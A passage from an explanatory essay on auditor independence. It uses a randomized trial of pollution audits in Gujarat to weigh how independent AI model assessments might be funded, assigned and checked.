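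Credit ratings provide more direct evidence that fees matter. Duflo and colleagues describe a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. In another study, an agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than colleagues closer to the commercial side. Neither study assigned the source of payment at random, so other differences between the agencies or teams could explain part of the results.

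American reforms have mostly not changed how companies choose their auditors. After Enron, Congress put auditors under an oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to companies they audited. Three former heads of the securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

### The trial in Gujarat

Gujarat had required yearly audits of its more polluting factories since 1996, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the factory's air and water pollution, and reported to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

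The audit system had several safeguards. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. Each team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm had to leave a factory after three years. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

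The sample consisted of all 473 eligible factories in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly put 233 in a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money, raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. This covered the average cost of an audit and left a modest profit.
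- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some factories in the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but in the repeat checks 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose that range, since it shows compliance without being suspiciously low.

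Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than repeat checks found it. In the reformed system, the gap was about five points. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest firms.

Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. Part of this difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the other group. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers had reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

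*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own research centre, J-PAL, reports a 28% reduction in air and water pollution. But the paper found a clear improvement only in water. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations, so a factory slightly above the limit risked little from an honest report. The regulator issued closure warnings or ordered power cuts in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

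The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300.

### Why the trial cannot isolate payment

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. There were too few factories to test each part separately, and the researchers doubted that some parts would work alone. If auditors had been paid more but not checked, they could have kept the extra money and invented the same readings. If they had been checked but factories still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still have brought them work. If they had been assigned at random but paid 24,000 rupees, they could not have afforded to take the measurements.

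The researchers found some clues about the separate effects. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, though something else could have changed at the same time. Audit firms that the colleges had recently checked also became more accurate at factories in the old system. If that tentative result is right, the prospect of a check can improve an auditor's work even when the client still chooses and pays the auditor.

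The Gujarat trial supports part of the case for accreditation. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN argues in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that paid audits will always appear less impartial, so accreditors should make sure auditors follow the rules. But Gujarat's auditors already needed certification and could lose it for a false report. Accreditation that mostly checks qualifications could fail in the same way unless someone also repeats a sample of the auditors' work.

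Gujarat adopted only some of the changes. Its regulator approved them in 2012 and obtained the High Court's permission in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and factories pay a fixed fee. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), officials had not yet introduced on-site repeat checks, possibly because of staffing, money or the influence of existing auditors. The trial did not test Gujarat's version, in which factories pay but cannot choose the auditor or bargain over the price.

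The idea also spread slowly. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered versions of the scheme but had not adopted one by 2019. On 29 August 2025, India's national government issued audit rules that also assign auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, warns that gaps in transparency and in the allocation of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

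### Other ways to fund AI assessments

The main proposals for AI differ in who chooses the assessor and who can end its work.

| Source of money | Who chooses the assessor | Who can dismiss it | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assessed developer | The developer | The developer | Leniency towards the client |
| Developers' common fund | The fund's managers | The fund, under pressure from its contributors | Leniency towards the industry |
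| Compulsory levy | A public or independent body | That body | Political pressure, and an interest in the industry's growth if the levy rises with it |
| Insurer | The insurer | The insurer, or the developer by changing insurers | Neglect of harms that produce no claims |
| Regulator's budget | The regulator | The regulator or the government | Political pressure |
| Customers | One customer or a group | The same customers | Neglect of harm to other people |
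| Philanthropy | Donors choose whom to fund, and the assessor usually chooses its projects | Donors, by not renewing a grant | Attention to the dangers that worry donors |

Koivula and Tlaie propose the most detailed plan for a common fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at 2025 levels. That is similar to the average audit fee of a large American listed company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would choose and pay the assessors, rotate them between developers and give them a protected way to report interference.

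An assessor could then criticise one developer and still expect work from the fund. Reporting something that embarrassed all the contributors might be harder, such as evidence that a safety test they all use doesn't work. Developers could also stop contributing to a voluntary fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, to start the fund, so the rules for appointing its managers would need particular care. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute too. The fund would then not depend entirely on companies that sell models.

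A levy would stop developers from leaving. Brundage and colleagues think even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of AI auditing. But if the levy were a percentage of AI spending, a report that slowed the industry would also reduce the money for future reports. A fixed annual amount, set several years ahead, would avoid this.

Brundage and colleagues call insurers natural clients for auditors because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. The idea has a long history in Germany, where a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865 led more than 20 entrepreneurs to found an association that inspected and insured boilers. It grew into the first TÜV, one of a group of organisations that now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. Koivula and Tlaie think insurance for AI would also need strong liability laws, because an AI failure could affect many countries at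 once, while a boiler explosion usually harms people nearby. Insurers also compete for customers, so a developer could switch to one with less demanding inspectors.

Paying assessors from a regulator's budget comes closest to the Gujarat trial, where the factories did not pay. But it carries a political risk, as the White House showed when it stopped the American testing centre from publishing its assessments. A regulator could instead assign the assessor and set the fee but bill the developer, as Gujarat has done with factories since 2015. This needs no new fund, and the developer couldn't reward a lenient assessor with more work. Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. It could carry out the repeat checks that Gujarat left out.

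Customers have good reason to want honest tests before they buy. A group of hospitals could share the cost of testing a diagnostic chatbot. Rating agencies paid by investors are a rough precedent. But if a few hospitals paid and published the results, others could use them for free. The hospitals would also have little reason to pay for a test of whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid. And once a hospital has trained its staff to use the chatbot, it may dislike a damaging report as much as the developer would.

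Philanthropy lets METR refuse developers' fees, and it can pay for work that no customer would buy. Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field.

The best-supported arrangement is the one tested in Gujarat, in which an outside body assigns the assessor, the fee is high enough for proper work, and someone repeats part of that work. Whether the money first comes from developers, taxpayers or a levy probably matters less than whether the developer can influence who gets it.

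### How well the trial transfers to AI

Pollution is much easier to check than AI systems. In Gujarat, the auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places with the same methods, so a large gap between their readings was hard to excuse. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation start-up Humane Intelligence, told Fathom that "a hundred percent of the time" her work includes helping the client define a good result. Shea Brown, the head of BABL AI, said that repeatable tests of AI agents are very difficult and that results are hard to compare when firms use their own tests.

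Repeat checks would still work for some AI assessments. A second team could rerun a fifth of SecureBio's automated biology tasks on the same version of a model, repeating each one several times because the answers vary. METR's judgement of how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research would be much harder to check, since two careful, honest teams could disagree. If assessors earned bonuses for agreeing with each other, they might avoid reporting unusual findings, including correct ones.

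An alternative is to give assessors a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, a regulator could have researchers train a model with a hidden fault, such as failing to detect heart attacks in women under 50, and mix it with the ordinary models sent for assessment. An assessor that kept missing such faults would lose assignments. This would measure skill and care better than agreement between assessors, though only for faults that researchers know how to create.

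Random assignment also requires enough assessors. In the trial's first year, 42 firms were auditing the factories, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it needed. A random draw among frontier AI evaluators could give a biology test to an organisation that specialises in testing for deception, so assignment would have to be done within each speciality. Some specialities may have only one or two qualified organisations. Better-paid, more secure work might attract new ones, but not within a year.

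Reassigning assessors at random every year would also waste what they had learned about each developer. An assessor might need months to learn how a developer trains its models and where it keeps its records. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where learning about a client is costly. A three-year appointment that the developer could not end would preserve that knowledge, although the assessor's staff would have more time to befriend the people they assess.

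Changing who pays assessors would not give them access. In Gujarat, a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the factories in the sample submitted none in a given year, often claiming that they were exempt. A frontier developer in the United States usually faces no such penalty for refusing an assessor or allowing it only a few days with a model. A common fund would not change that unless developers had to accept minimum terms of access before they knew which assessor they would get.

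Gujarat's auditors also booked their visits in advance, so a factory could run its boilers more gently on the day. An AI developer could likewise supply an unusually well-protected version of a model for an announced test. Repeated, unannounced checks on the version that customers use would make this harder.

Better reports changed behaviour in Gujarat because the regulator already punished extreme violations. Few AI developers face the threat of similar punishment for what an assessor finds. More honest audits could still help a hospital avoid a bad chatbot, but they might not make a developer delay a profitable model.

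There are too few frontier developers to repeat the trial on them, but it would be more feasible in the larger market for AI certificates. A certification scheme with several hundred customers could randomly assign auditors to half of them at a fixed fee and let the rest choose as usual. A separate team would recheck a fifth of the audits in each group. If the companies that chose their own auditor passed more often but did no better in the rechecks, the scheme would have good reason to stop letting them choose.
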